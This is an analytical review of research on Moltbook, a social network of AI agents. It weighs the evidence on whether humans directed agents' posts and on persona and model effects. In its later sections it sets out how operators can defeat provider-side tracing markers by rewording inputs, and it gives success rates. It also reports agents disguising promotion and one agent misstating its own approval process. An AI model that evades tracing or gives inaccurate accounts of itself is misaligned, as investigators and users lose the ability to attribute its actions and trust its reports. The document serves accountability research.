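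The method could have produced this result. If an account posted before the outage and again soon afterwards, its record contains a long gap, which raises its CoV. Accounts that joined after the restart have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look irregular even if they all ran on timers. The 36.9% also seems to come from the earlier classification, and the difference would be smaller against the later figure of 54.8%.

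The interpretation is uncertain even without this problem. If every agent needed a new key, the order in which agents returned shows which operators were paying attention, but an operator can watch an agent closely without telling it what to write.

The paper also gives two incompatible explanations of which agents came back first. In one passage, human-influenced agents led the return because autonomous agents had to wait for their operators to reconnect them. In another, heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before human operators did. The paper uses the second claim to explain the high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February. The figures being explained could both be right, since one covers six hours and the other several days.

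The dates are also inconsistent. Li writes that the site went down on 31 January at about 17:35 UTC and came back on 3 February at about 13:25, which is almost 68 hours, not 44. The introduction gives 1 February as the start, and an outage that began at 17:35 on that day would have lasted 44 hours, so one of the dates may be wrong.

It is doubtful that the whole site was down on either set of dates:

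- Eziz's archive has no comments from the morning of 31 January to 04:20 on 2 February, but it has 38,166 posts from that period. It then has more than 220,000 comments over the next 63.5 hours, which include the last day and a half of Li's outage.
- Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February.
- Lewis quotes posts from 1 and 2 February.
- Wiz's researchers edited a live post in the early hours of 1 February.

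Moltbook may have closed briefly, or some agents may have lost access while others kept posting. If many accounts kept posting, the outage distorted fewer CoV values than the calculation above suggests, but it also wasn't a clean shutdown that Li could use as an experiment.

Li's other checks give mixed results. In the abstract, Li describes the timing signal as converging with evidence from content and ownership. In one analysis, accounts with irregular timing scored higher on signs such as promotion and task-completion language, with the average rising from 0.057 among the most regular accounts to 0.118 among the least regular. Elsewhere, Li reports no significant association between timing and such content, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li attributes this to timing and content capturing different aspects of human influence. That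 may be true, since an agent can write advertisements on a timer if its persona file includes instructions to do so, but it means the content evidence cannot confirm what the timing labels indicate.

Li finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Several of the contradictions seem to be left over from an earlier version with less data.

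### The first posts on six viral themes

Li searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had attracted press attention, classified its author by timing, and compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | First post found | First poster's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
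| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not given | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Platform-suggested |
| Secret languages | Not given | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four first posters had enough posts to classify, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones and a 39% chance of including at least three irregular ones. The first posters' timing is therefore roughly what would be expected if timing were unrelated to starting a viral theme.

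All four dated posts also appeared before Moltbook fixed its database, so someone other than the operator could have written any of them, though nobody has shown that this happened.

The search keywords for hostility to humans included "humans are", which also appears in friendly posts. Those for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered the post too sophisticated for an AI to have written unprompted, but this is a weak argument because language models routinely write fluent comparisons between fields.

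Lewis's data include what seems to be the same post about error correction, by an agent called Dominus. Later that night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software was submitting text from the account on the same night that, by Li's reading, a person was behind it. This makes it less likely that a person was writing everything by hand, though an operator could still have suggested the topic or asked for the first post.

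The founding post of Crustafarianism read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li saw the absurd humour and exact number as marks of human creativity. A model could also produce both, especially on a site called Moltbook, with software recently called Moltbot. The word "remain" suggests somebody had already taken a seat, so the religion may have begun somewhere else. A person may well have invented the religion, but the post's wording isn't enough to show that.

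Li also treated a fall of more than half in a theme's share as evidence that the theme had depended on people. By that rule, "my human" would also be human-seeded, though Li classed it as platform-suggested, because its share fell further than that of consciousness or Crustafarianism. The changing mix of content may have lowered the share of "my human", and it could also explain much of the general decline. Li's later period includes 9 February, when nearly all posts were code for minting a cryptocurrency. If such posts made up half of Li's later data, every other theme's share would halve even if agents wrote about it as often as before.

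This could also explain why cryptocurrency promotion appears to have declined just as minting took over the site. Li identified promotion by keywords such as "crypto", "memecoin" and "$CLAW", none of which appear in a typical minting post. The sevenfold fall in hostility to humans is harder to explain this way. Some people may really have stopped asking for hostile posts, perhaps because they lost interest once the press had written about them.

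### Whether the first poster explains the rest

Even if a person wrote the first post on a theme, other agents had to take it up. In Smallville, the researchers planted the idea of a party, but the agents spread the news themselves. On Moltbook, later posts on a theme could come from agents that had read the first one, from other operators who had seen it in the press, or from agents that would have written about the subject anyway. The last is especially plausible for consciousness, which copies of Claude also raised when talking only to each other. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments on that theme, and knowing who wrote the first one tells us little about most of them.

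Li argues that the themes did not spread through conversation, because on average 91% of the material on them was in posts rather than comments. For consciousness, the share was 88%. However, Li collected every post but only 11.6% of the comments. If the missing comments mentioned consciousness as often as the collected ones, the share in posts would be about 47%. This estimate is rough because the collected comments came mostly from busy threads, but the 88% figure is certainly too high to take at face value. A high share in posts also wouldn't show that people had planted the themes, since agents with similar files might each write about consciousness without replying to anyone.

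Lewis traced one idea, the *isnad*, that is much easier to follow because its name is unusual. An isnad is the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet Muhammad is authentic. On 29 January an agent called AI-Noon commented on Dominus's post about error correction and described the isnad as an early way of catching errors in information. AI-Noon was an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, and its instructions included Sufi traditions and prayer reminders. Within hours another agent, eudaemon_0, picked up AI-Noon's vocabulary and used the idea of an isnad to discuss how agents could check where software and memories came from.

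By 8 February, other accounts had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. Of these, 1,431 named eudaemon_0, only 34 named AI-Noon, and more than two thirds named neither.

It is unlikely that many agents independently chose an Arabic term from religious scholarship to describe computer security. The word's oddness is evidence of copying, as with the misspelt tags on Flickr. The figure counts posts and comments, not agents, so a few prolific accounts may have written many of them. Some operators may also have spread the term. Lewis has not seen eudaemon_0's memory files, and only infers that it saved the idea there.

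The idea probably came from one household's instructions, and eudaemon_0's interest in it also fits its work building a security tool for its owner. One agent reading another brought the two together. If Li's method had labelled AI-Noon as human-influenced, the label would have been partly correct about the idea's source but would not have explained why thousands of later posts used it.

### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

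The evidence of human involvement is much stronger for bulk commenting. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4%) in Li's early data. Almost all of their comments with a readable timestamp came on one day, 5 February. The accounts mostly targeted new posts with few upvotes and commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with an average of 2.4 hours for other comments.

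Comments from at least two of the four accounts appeared on 877 posts. The typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts with a script.

The four accounts were almost certainly scripted. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook had introduced a limit of 100 comments a day on 31 January. EnronEnjoyer alone wrote 46,074, so somebody must have found a way round the limit or discovered that it didn't work. It is less certain that one person ran all four accounts, because separate scripts monitoring the same list of new posts could also reach a post within seconds of each other. Li found that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and acknowledges that this counts against a single operator. The best evidence for a connection is that all four accounts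 became active on the same day and then practically stopped, but Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat that day, and the whole site was unusually busy.

The four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's early data, but their output equals only 3.4% of the 3.86 million comments that Moltbook's own counters showed by 10 February. The 32.4% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole site.

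Other accounts also commented at high speed. ClaudeOpenBot wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, typically 2.2 seconds apart. In Li's full data, 174,282 comments had no author's name. Li suggests that the platform may have automated these comments or that someone may have deliberately hidden who wrote them. A data collection problem is also possible, because only 0.4% of comments in Eziz's first-week archive lacked an author.

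People used these accounts to publish automated text on Moltbook on a large scale. The timing of the comments doesn't show whether a language model wrote each one or a program filled in templates. In either case, an operator had decided that the account should comment on as many posts as possible, so the volume was prompted.

### Decay through reply chains

Li also asked how long human influence lasts once other agents begin to reply. The abstract gives a half-life of 0.65 levels of conversation, so half the influence would be gone before the first reply. To estimate this, Li used 267 threads that contained replies to replies and compared the average number of words at each level in threads started by irregular accounts with those started by regular ones.

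| Level | Started by an irregular account | Started by a regular account |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | 119 words | 67 words |
| Comment on the post | 65 words | 68 words |
| Reply to a comment | 16 words | 38 words |

Li fitted a curve of exponential decay to such figures:

y(d) = a·e<sup>−λd</sup> + c

where *d* is the level, *a* is the part that fades, *c* is the level it settles at, and λ is the speed of decay. The half-life is ln 2/λ. Li found half-lives of 0.58 for irregular accounts' threads and 0.72 for regular ones, and 0.65 is the average of the two.

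The curve does not describe the second group well. With a half-life of 0.72, about 62% of the part that fades should be gone by the first comment, but the average length rose slightly, from 67 to 68 words. Three levels are also too few to test a curve with three adjustable parameters.

The larger problem is that word count does not measure influence. Replies are often shorter than posts on human forums too, and a ten-word reply can fully adopt a post's argument. If a person planted a conspiracy theory and every reply briefly agreed with it, Li's measure would show the person's influence disappearing. To measure whether that influence lasted, researchers would have to check if replies kept the original topic, claims or wording.

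Li measured promotional content separately. It made up 21.8% of original posts, 27.8% of comments on posts, and 7.2% of replies to comments, so it did not decline steadily either. Comments may have had the highest share because spammers wanted to be seen directly under a new post.

The paper is also inconsistent about which threads attracted more discussion. In the introduction, regular accounts' threads average more comments than irregular accounts' threads (24.8 against 21.8). In the later analysis, irregular accounts' threads average more (24.3 against 14.7). Li says the later result reverses a preliminary one, but the introduction still contains the old figures.

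### What the timing can still show

Some of Li's classifications are probably right. A person is unlikely to post at nearly equal intervals day and night for a week, so the 584 accounts with a CoV below 0.3 were probably running on timers, at least those with long histories. But regular timing doesn't show that a model chose what to write, because a script can post the same advertisement every four hours. One cluster of posts about minting a cryptocurrency came mostly from accounts that Li counted as autonomous.

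Very short gaps between comments are also informative because they can rule out a person typing the comments live. Lewis found that eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and that two of them, each over 700 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart. Lewis says such patterns rule out human puppeteering, but an operator could still have told the agent in the morning to promote a security tool and left it to write hundreds of comments.

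Operators can also influence their agents without prompting any particular post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. Zerhoudi and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the words in owners' and agents' profiles, but a profile is only a few words long and offers much less to compare than a history of posts.

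The resemblance could come from an owner describing their own interests in the persona file, writing some of the agent's posts, or using the agent every day for work, so that their language and concerns entered its context. Only writing posts would necessarily disrupt the agent's schedule. An agent that had absorbed its owner's politics through months of conversation could still post exactly every four hours, and Li's method would classify it as autonomous.

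## What outsiders cannot tell, and which records would help

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* includes an interview with a Moltbook operator, called User J, whose agent writes about the gap between thinking and physical action, with themes such as "reasoning is cheap; effect is expensive". According to the agent, User J's strategy is to "seed latent demand" for a product, apparently a way for agents to hire humans, and to mention it only when another agent asks. User J confirmed that the agent was there for promotion, and told the researchers that its words mattered little to him as long as the posts gained karma and avoided spam flags. The posts look like the spontaneous philosophising that made the site famous, and someone reading them would have had no way of knowing that they were promotional.

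In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the same uncertainty applies to every post on such a network.

### Two possible origins for every post

They give each post *p* a hidden variable, z<sub>p</sub>, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. An outsider sees only

X = (text, timing, community, votes, replies)

They conjecture that X is not enough to identify z<sub>p</sub> for an individual post if operators can give agents any private instructions before the observation starts.

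An outsider cannot rule out human direction from a post alone, because an operator could have prompted any post that an agent might write autonomously. Suppose an agent posts about memory in a philosophy submolt at three in the afternoon without being told to. An operator could have got the same post by telling the agent to write about memory in the style of that submolt at about three, or by dictating the exact words.

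This argument convincingly shows that nobody can be certain a post was autonomous, because an instruction could have produced the same post. But it doesn't rule out being certain that a post was directed. *When Agents Talk* reports that on 31 January, 4,999 posts appeared within one minute, mostly or entirely from an account called Hackerclaw, with a slogan that included "No more humans". An agent that wakes on a timer and writes one post at a time could not have done that, so somebody almost certainly ran a script.

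The argument also depends on the instructions being private and the model following them. A model might refuse some requests, but an operator with the agent's access key could then post the text directly.

Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that real instructions range from "be helpful" to full dictation. They use two categories because, if outsiders cannot tell even the extremes apart, they cannot make finer distinctions. But the "autonomous" category covers posts that came from the platform's suggestions, the model's training or other agents, so even a perfect method for finding z<sub>p</sub> would not show whether a post was part of an emergent pattern.

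Outsiders generally cannot tell whether an agent acted autonomously or on a person's instruction, but very fast reactions are an exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event sooner than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be autonomous. A slow response is not evidence either way.

The exception is weak because an operator can give a standing instruction, such as to comment on any security news as soon as it appears. A fast response therefore shows only that nobody wrote the instruction after the event, and someone may have asked for such comments beforehand. Fast responses should also be uncommon among agents on a timer. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes will notice an event 15 minutes later on average, which gives a person time to intervene. If a person needs at least one minute to do so, only about one such agent in 30 will wake before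 a person could have prompted it.

### From possible to probable

Two possible origins of a behaviour may not be equally likely. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, so ten heads don't prove that a coin has two heads. But a two-headed coin is 1,024 times as likely to produce that result, so ten heads are still strong evidence for one.

Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds of direction after seeing a pattern = odds before × P(pattern | directed) / P(pattern | autonomous)

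The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose half of all accounts are directed, so the odds start at 1 to 1, and some pattern is ten times as common among directed accounts as among autonomous ones. An account that shows the pattern then has 10 to 1 odds of being directed, so someone who guessed "directed" every time they saw it would be right about 91% of the time. The conjecture still holds, because an autonomous account could also show the pattern.

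The answer depends heavily on how common direction was to begin with:

| Share of accounts that are directed | Probability of direction after seeing the pattern |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |

Operators can also push the likelihood ratio towards 1 by making directed accounts look undirected. User J's agent reported that he watched for spam flags and warned it when its posts began to look automated.

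To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need labelled cases, meaning accounts for which they know who decided what. Suppose they had 100 directed accounts and 100 autonomous ones, and found the pattern in 40 of the first group and 4 of the second. The ratio would be 10. But because only four autonomous accounts showed the pattern, the true rate among such accounts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The ratio could then be between about 4 and 36, and the 91% could be between 80% and 97%.

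Nobody has published such a set of accounts for Moltbook. Li, who used irregular timing as a sign of human prompting, says that attribution is "not inherently intractable" given the right tools and signals. The conjecture is compatible with that view. But without labelled cases, Li could not measure whether irregular timing is more common among directed accounts, or by how much.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, which draws on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, provides the closest thing to labelled cases. About 72% of the surveyed owners had given their agent a persona or material of their own. This helps describe how the agents were set up, but it is little help in judging any particular post, and Moltbook does not record whether a person drafted or edited one. The sample is also unusual because the researchers surveyed only owners of agents whose posts were more distinctive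 than average, and 53 of the 285 people they invited gave usable answers.

Asking the agents would not produce reliable labels. User H's agent said that it could not post replies without his approval. User H told the researchers that the system had no approval step and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours.

Outsiders can identify an account from its text far more easily than they can identify who is directing it. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier named the author of a text correctly 89.6% of the time for Moltbook agents and 45.8% for Reddit users. The agents' posts also varied less in length. A fixed persona file, a particular model or an operator's script could each produce such a recognisable style. If a post doesn't fit an account's usual style, somebody else might have written it, or the model might have changed.

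### What groups can and cannot show

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that researchers can still compare large groups of agents, even if they cannot classify individual posts. They cite Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one:

P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

A share estimated from 18,750 agents has at least a 95% chance of being within one percentage point of the true share. This assumes that the agents are independent, which may not be true if they copy each other or have the same owner.

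Zerhoudi and colleagues formed the groups by scoring 46,872 agents on five signals. A verified email address and a link to an owner each counted for 25% of the score, karma for 20%, and the follower-to-following and comment-to-post ratios for 15% each. The top 40% became the high-validation group and the bottom 40% the low-validation group.

| Measure | High validation | Low validation |
|---|---|---|
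| One-off participation | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Spread across communities | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Burstiness of timing | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Consistency of style | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average upvotes | 2.71 | 1.73 |
| Average depth of replies | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| Average number of communities | 2.31 | 1.15 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues present the last three rows as a check, because they did not use those outcomes to form the groups. But karma reflects the approval an agent has received, so agents with high karma should have more upvotes anyway. The number of communities nearly repeats the second row. Reply depth is a better check, but it differs only slightly between the groups. According to the paper's summary of the data, every agent's profile had information about an owner. If that means every agent had a linked owner, a quarter of the score was the same for all of them.

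The difference between the groups does seem to matter in practice. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a model to predict upvotes and measured its accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When low-validation agents made up half of the training data, the AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. Someone training a recommendation system on Moltbook data might therefore want to filter by these signals.

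None of this shows which group contains more human-directed agents. An owner who verifies an email address may dictate every post or never look at the agent again. The timing of posts doesn't show it either. On the usual definition of burstiness, −0.02 corresponds to a coefficient of variation of about 0.95 and −0.33 to about 0.5, so by Li's reasoning the low-validation agents would be more autonomous. But they also seem to post less, and accounts with few posts tend to look regular.

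Some algebra shows what is missing. If a share π of a group is directed, the group's average on any measure is

average = π*d* + (1 − π)*a*

where *d* is the average for directed agents and *a* the average for autonomous ones. Two groups give two equations, but there are four unknowns: *d*, *a* and a value of π for each group. Take one-off participation. If directed agents never took part just once and autonomous agents always did, 82% of the high-validation group and 48% of the low-validation group would be directed. If it were the other way round, the shares would be 18% and 52%. The shares could also be equal, with the groups differing for some other reason. A modest set of labelled accounts would give estimates of *d* and *a*, and researchers could then estimate how many agents in each group were directed without classifying a single post. They would still have to assume that *d* and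 *a* are the same in both groups.

Until then, researchers can limit what they claim. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that Moltbook's most active account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation. It also states that nobody checked whether all the accounts were non-human, so it draws conclusions only about the text, not about machines as opposed to people.

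### Records that would narrow the uncertainty

A post raises three separate questions: whether an AI wrote it, who owns the agent, and who chose the content. Most of the available records are enough to answer at most one of them.

| Record | Did an AI write the post? | Who owns the agent? | Who chose the content? | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse CAPTCHA | No | No | No | Almost none |
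| Verified ownership | No | Partly | No | Ties the agent's posts to a person |
| Persona files and prompts | No | Only if they name the owner | Partly | Can reveal personal details and business plans |
| Logs of operator messages and model calls | Yes, if the post matches the output | Usually | Largely | Very high |
| Marker-based tracing | Not by itself | Yes, down to an account with the model's provider | No | Moderate, with safeguards |

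#### The reverse CAPTCHA

Moltbook's CAPTCHA, the arithmetic problem in garbled text, is meant to keep out people rather than software. According to *When Agents Talk*, a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, and can then submit whatever text they like. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an AI wrote the post. The test may still be worth having, because it makes casual posting by hand more tedious without revealing anything about anyone.

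#### Verified ownership

Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. Requiring a human to claim each agent makes this harder. In the data behind *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 97% of agents displayed the X account that had claimed them. This account was the only public link from an agent to a person.

That link often breaks. When the researchers looked up 1,494 of these accounts, all belonging to recently active agents, 213 had been suspended or no longer existed under that name. Five of the 65 people who reached the end of the survey did not confirm that they owned the agent in question. An X account can also be anonymous, and one person can have several.

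Owners who do use their real accounts lose considerable privacy. The lookup cost about $15, and by following links from the profiles, the researchers also found usable email addresses for the owners of 58 agents. They used these only to send invitations, but anyone offended by an agent's post could look up its owner the same way. Moltbook could instead verify owners privately and publish only which agents share an owner. Researchers could then count operators and account for groups of agents controlled by one person, without naming anybody.

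#### Persona files and prompts

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that platforms could partly resolve the attribution problem by disclosing agents' prompts. Disclosure would show whether an idea was in an agent's instructions before it appeared in a post. In User J's case, it would probably have exposed the marketing plan.

A persona file may still leave out much of what shapes a post. User K's agent writes about markets from a daily briefing that he prepares, but never sees all of it. By the agent's account, his code silently deletes most of its drafts for breaking his rules. The persona file would include neither the briefing nor the code. Researchers would also need every version of the file with its date, because about two thirds of the surveyed owners changed their agent's set-up at least once a week and a single snapshot would quickly go out of date.

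An agent's files can contain its owner's name, interests and work, and agents already disclose some of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues used text pattern matching to flag 26.8% of posts as disclosing private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. They treat such disclosures as a possible sign that a human directed the agent, but an agent may mention its owner's city only because the city is in its files.

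Owners could limit what they disclose by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the file and showing the file itself only to an auditor. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but the auditor could use it to confirm that nobody had changed the file since the fingerprint was published.

#### Logs of messages and model calls

A complete log would contain the model's output and everything in the agent's context when it wrote a post, including the persona file, the operator's messages and the posts it had just read. If the output matches the post, a model produced the text. If a post has no matching output, someone probably submitted it by another route.

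The log would also show whether an operator had asked for the post. Influence short of a request is harder to judge. If an owner had discussed Buddhism with the agent that evening, the log would show the conversation but not whether the agent would have written about Buddhism anyway. But researchers could use the log to run the same model many times, with and without the conversation, and compare how often it wrote about Buddhism.

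By default, an OpenClaw agent checks Moltbook in the same session it uses to chat with its owner, so a complete log could include the owner's emails, health questions and work. An operator could also edit a log before handing it over, but the company that hosts the model may have its own copy, which the operator cannot change.

### Tracing an agent through its model's provider

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the provider's copy to find the account behind a harmful agent. The proposal was a response to cases like a 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations, but nobody knew that OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations connected.

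The protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised investigator puts a marker in something the agent will read, such as a message or a web page, and notes when the agent reads it.
2. The investigator sends the marker and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
3. Each company searches the text that its customers' agents sent to its models during that window.
4. If it finds a match, it identifies the account, which it can warn or suspend, or report to the investigator.

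The simplest marker is a unique code, such as a made-up reference number. In tests where the text reached the model unaltered, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can destroy the code by having software reword everything before the model sees it.

For such operators, they use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many conversations have an angry caller, so one property is not enough to identify anyone. The investigator therefore secretly picks several from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table shows results with five properties. A match required four of them for web pages and hacking exercises, and three for conversations. In the last attack, the operator knows the full list and rewrites any property on it.

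| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list can therefore usually escape detection in conversations. The operator could also discard every input that contains too many listed properties, but at the stricter settings tested, an agent would lose 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary web pages.

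The last column matters most to anyone wrongly accused. If a provider has 10,000 conversations in the time window and one belongs to the agent, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 false matches. Requiring six of nine properties to match reduces that to about 20, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to review. Unique codes don't have this problem, so they are much better evidence when they survive.

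Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, but did not search any provider's real logs. The method cannot trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers.

On Moltbook, an investigator could reply to an agent's post with a comment containing a unique code and wait for the agent's next visit. If the code then appeared in a model provider's logs, they would show whose account had sent the comment to a model. This would not prove that the model wrote the agent's posts, because an operator who writes them by hand might have pasted the comment into a chatbot to ask what it meant.

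The protocol does not reveal who chose the content, but the log entry it finds might. An OpenClaw agent sends its persona file with every call to the model, often along with recent messages from its owner, so the provider would have these instructions alongside the marker. Chocron and colleagues do not propose reading them. They keep the search inside the provider, limit it to authorised requests that leave an audit trail, and withhold unrelated customers' text from the investigator. Reading the instructions would help more than any other record here in establishing who chose the content, but it would give investigators access to private conversations. That is hard to justify for a question such as whether someone started a lobster religion as a joke.

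## Field experiments with known configurations

In these field experiments, researchers run their own agents on a live platform alongside other people's. They know the model, the persona files and the prompt that starts each session without having to ask an operator, so they can rule out secret prompting of their agents by a stranger. Unlike in a simulated town, the other accounts and their posts are real.

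The researchers control only their own agents. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that only a platform's staff can change its ranking or moderation, even when outside researchers help design the study. Researchers on Moltbook can therefore choose their own agent's instructions, but not what other accounts post.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. A timer started each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it in their persona file, four in their model, and four in their operating rules, which the researchers added to AGENTS.md. All thirteen had the same checklist for visiting the site.

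The table shows the control and the agents with a different persona or model.

| Agent | What differed | Words per post or comment | Contradiction rate | Question rate | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 10.8% | 7.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona | 9.3 | 3.2% | 0% | 5 |
| Mirror | Persona | 84.3 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Contrarian | Persona | 122.1 | 32.7% | 23.4% | 7 |
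| Explainer | Persona | 261.5 | 10.6% | 6.2% | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 15.4% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 13.6% | 2.6% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 20.2% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 16.3% | 2.1% | 5 |

The contradiction rate is the number of phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" divided by the number of sentences. It is a rough measure, because "the task was slow but it worked" counts as a contradiction.

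The agents with new personas largely behaved as their files described. Contrarian's file described disagreement as "a gift", and Contrarian had by far the highest contradiction rate. Oracle's file included the lines "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions", and Oracle averaged nine words and asked no questions.

### Whether the persona dominates

Wilson and colleagues call the persona "the dominant behavioral lever" in their abstract, but they later write that no configuration layer "dominates universally". The later claim fits their results better.

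The case for the persona's dominance rests mainly on length, but the two most extreme agents had instructions about it. Oracle's file recommended single sentences, and Explainer's called for every idea to be "fully unpacked", with plenty of analogies and examples. Mirror and Contrarian, which had no such direct instructions, averaged 84 and 122 words, a difference of 38. The four substituted models differed by up to 120 words with the same default persona. An operator can therefore set length almost at will through the persona file, but if the file doesn't specify length, the persona may matter less than the model.

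The researchers also chose the four personas to be as distinct as possible. This is a sensible way to test whether personas can affect behaviour, but it exaggerates how much of the variation among ordinary agents comes from their personas. If every agent on Moltbook used the default file, personas would explain none of the differences between agents, even if the file strongly affected how they all behaved.

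The control and the four persona agents started each session with the message "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage per your SOUL.md personality", which also encouraged them to follow their personas. The message to the agents with different models only asked them to engage with the platform. The four models can be compared with one another, but differences between them and the control may partly come from the wording.

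On some measures the model seems to have mattered at least as much as the persona. GPT 5.4, like Oracle, asked no questions, although nothing in its files forbade them. Sonnet and GPT posted in only one community each, whereas the control, with the same files, posted in eight. This suggests that the control's breadth came from its model, unless the different starting message caused the gap, but Wilson and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt and not the model. They also don't report how many posts and comments each agent made, and an agent that writes more has more chances to reach a new community.

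Each condition had only one agent, which matters most for the smaller differences. Wilson and colleagues use Opus's contradiction rate of 16.3%, against GPT's 15.4%, as part of their evidence that Claude models are more argumentative, but two agents with identical files and models might differ by as much.

A simulation with less extreme personas produced a different ranking. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) used the biographies and sample posts of real Moltbook agents as personas in 214 simulated networks. They ran the same persona on different models in different runs, and calculated how much of the variation in comments received per post came from the posting agent's model and how much from its persona.

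| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments and Mistral's Magistral Small the fewest. In runs that differed only in the assignment of models, the same persona received 23% fewer comments per post on Magistral than on gpt-oss.

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the model's influence grows as more models join the network. The choice of models could also produce this trend, because networks that contain both the most and the least popular model, gpt-oss and Magistral, will show a larger model effect. Only one in ten of the two-model pairings contained both, compared with three in ten of the three-model groups and all of the four-model runs.

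These figures also measure how other agents responded, not how the agent itself wrote, so they don't contradict the result on length. They show that how much persona matters relative to model depends on the outcome measured and on which personas and models the researchers include.

### Operating rules and memory

Wilson and colleagues' last four agents had either high or low autonomy, and either kept their memory files or lost them after every session. High-autonomy agents had permission to post freely and take positions. Low-autonomy agents were told to check that each action was necessary, accurate and safe.

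| Agent | Autonomy | Memory files | Words | Contradiction rate | Question rate | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | High | Kept | 89.0 | 6.3% | 18.6% | 8 |
| Drifter | High | Wiped | 66.2 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Low | Kept | 84.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4 |
| Ghost | Low | Wiped | 93.2 | 7.0% | 5.3% | 11 |

Ghost, which had no memory files, visited the most communities of all thirteen agents, despite a rule against joining new ones without careful consideration. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it doesn't form habits, but Drifter also had no memory files and visited fewer communities than Maverick. They also suggest that lack of memory explains Drifter's short posts, although Ghost wrote the longest posts in this group. There was only one agent for each combination, so these may just be differences between individual agents.

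The memory conditions may also have been less distinct than they look. OpenClaw kept one session open for each agent across visits and summarised older text when the session filled up. Unless the researchers cleared the session as well as the files, Ghost and Drifter could still have had earlier visits in their context.

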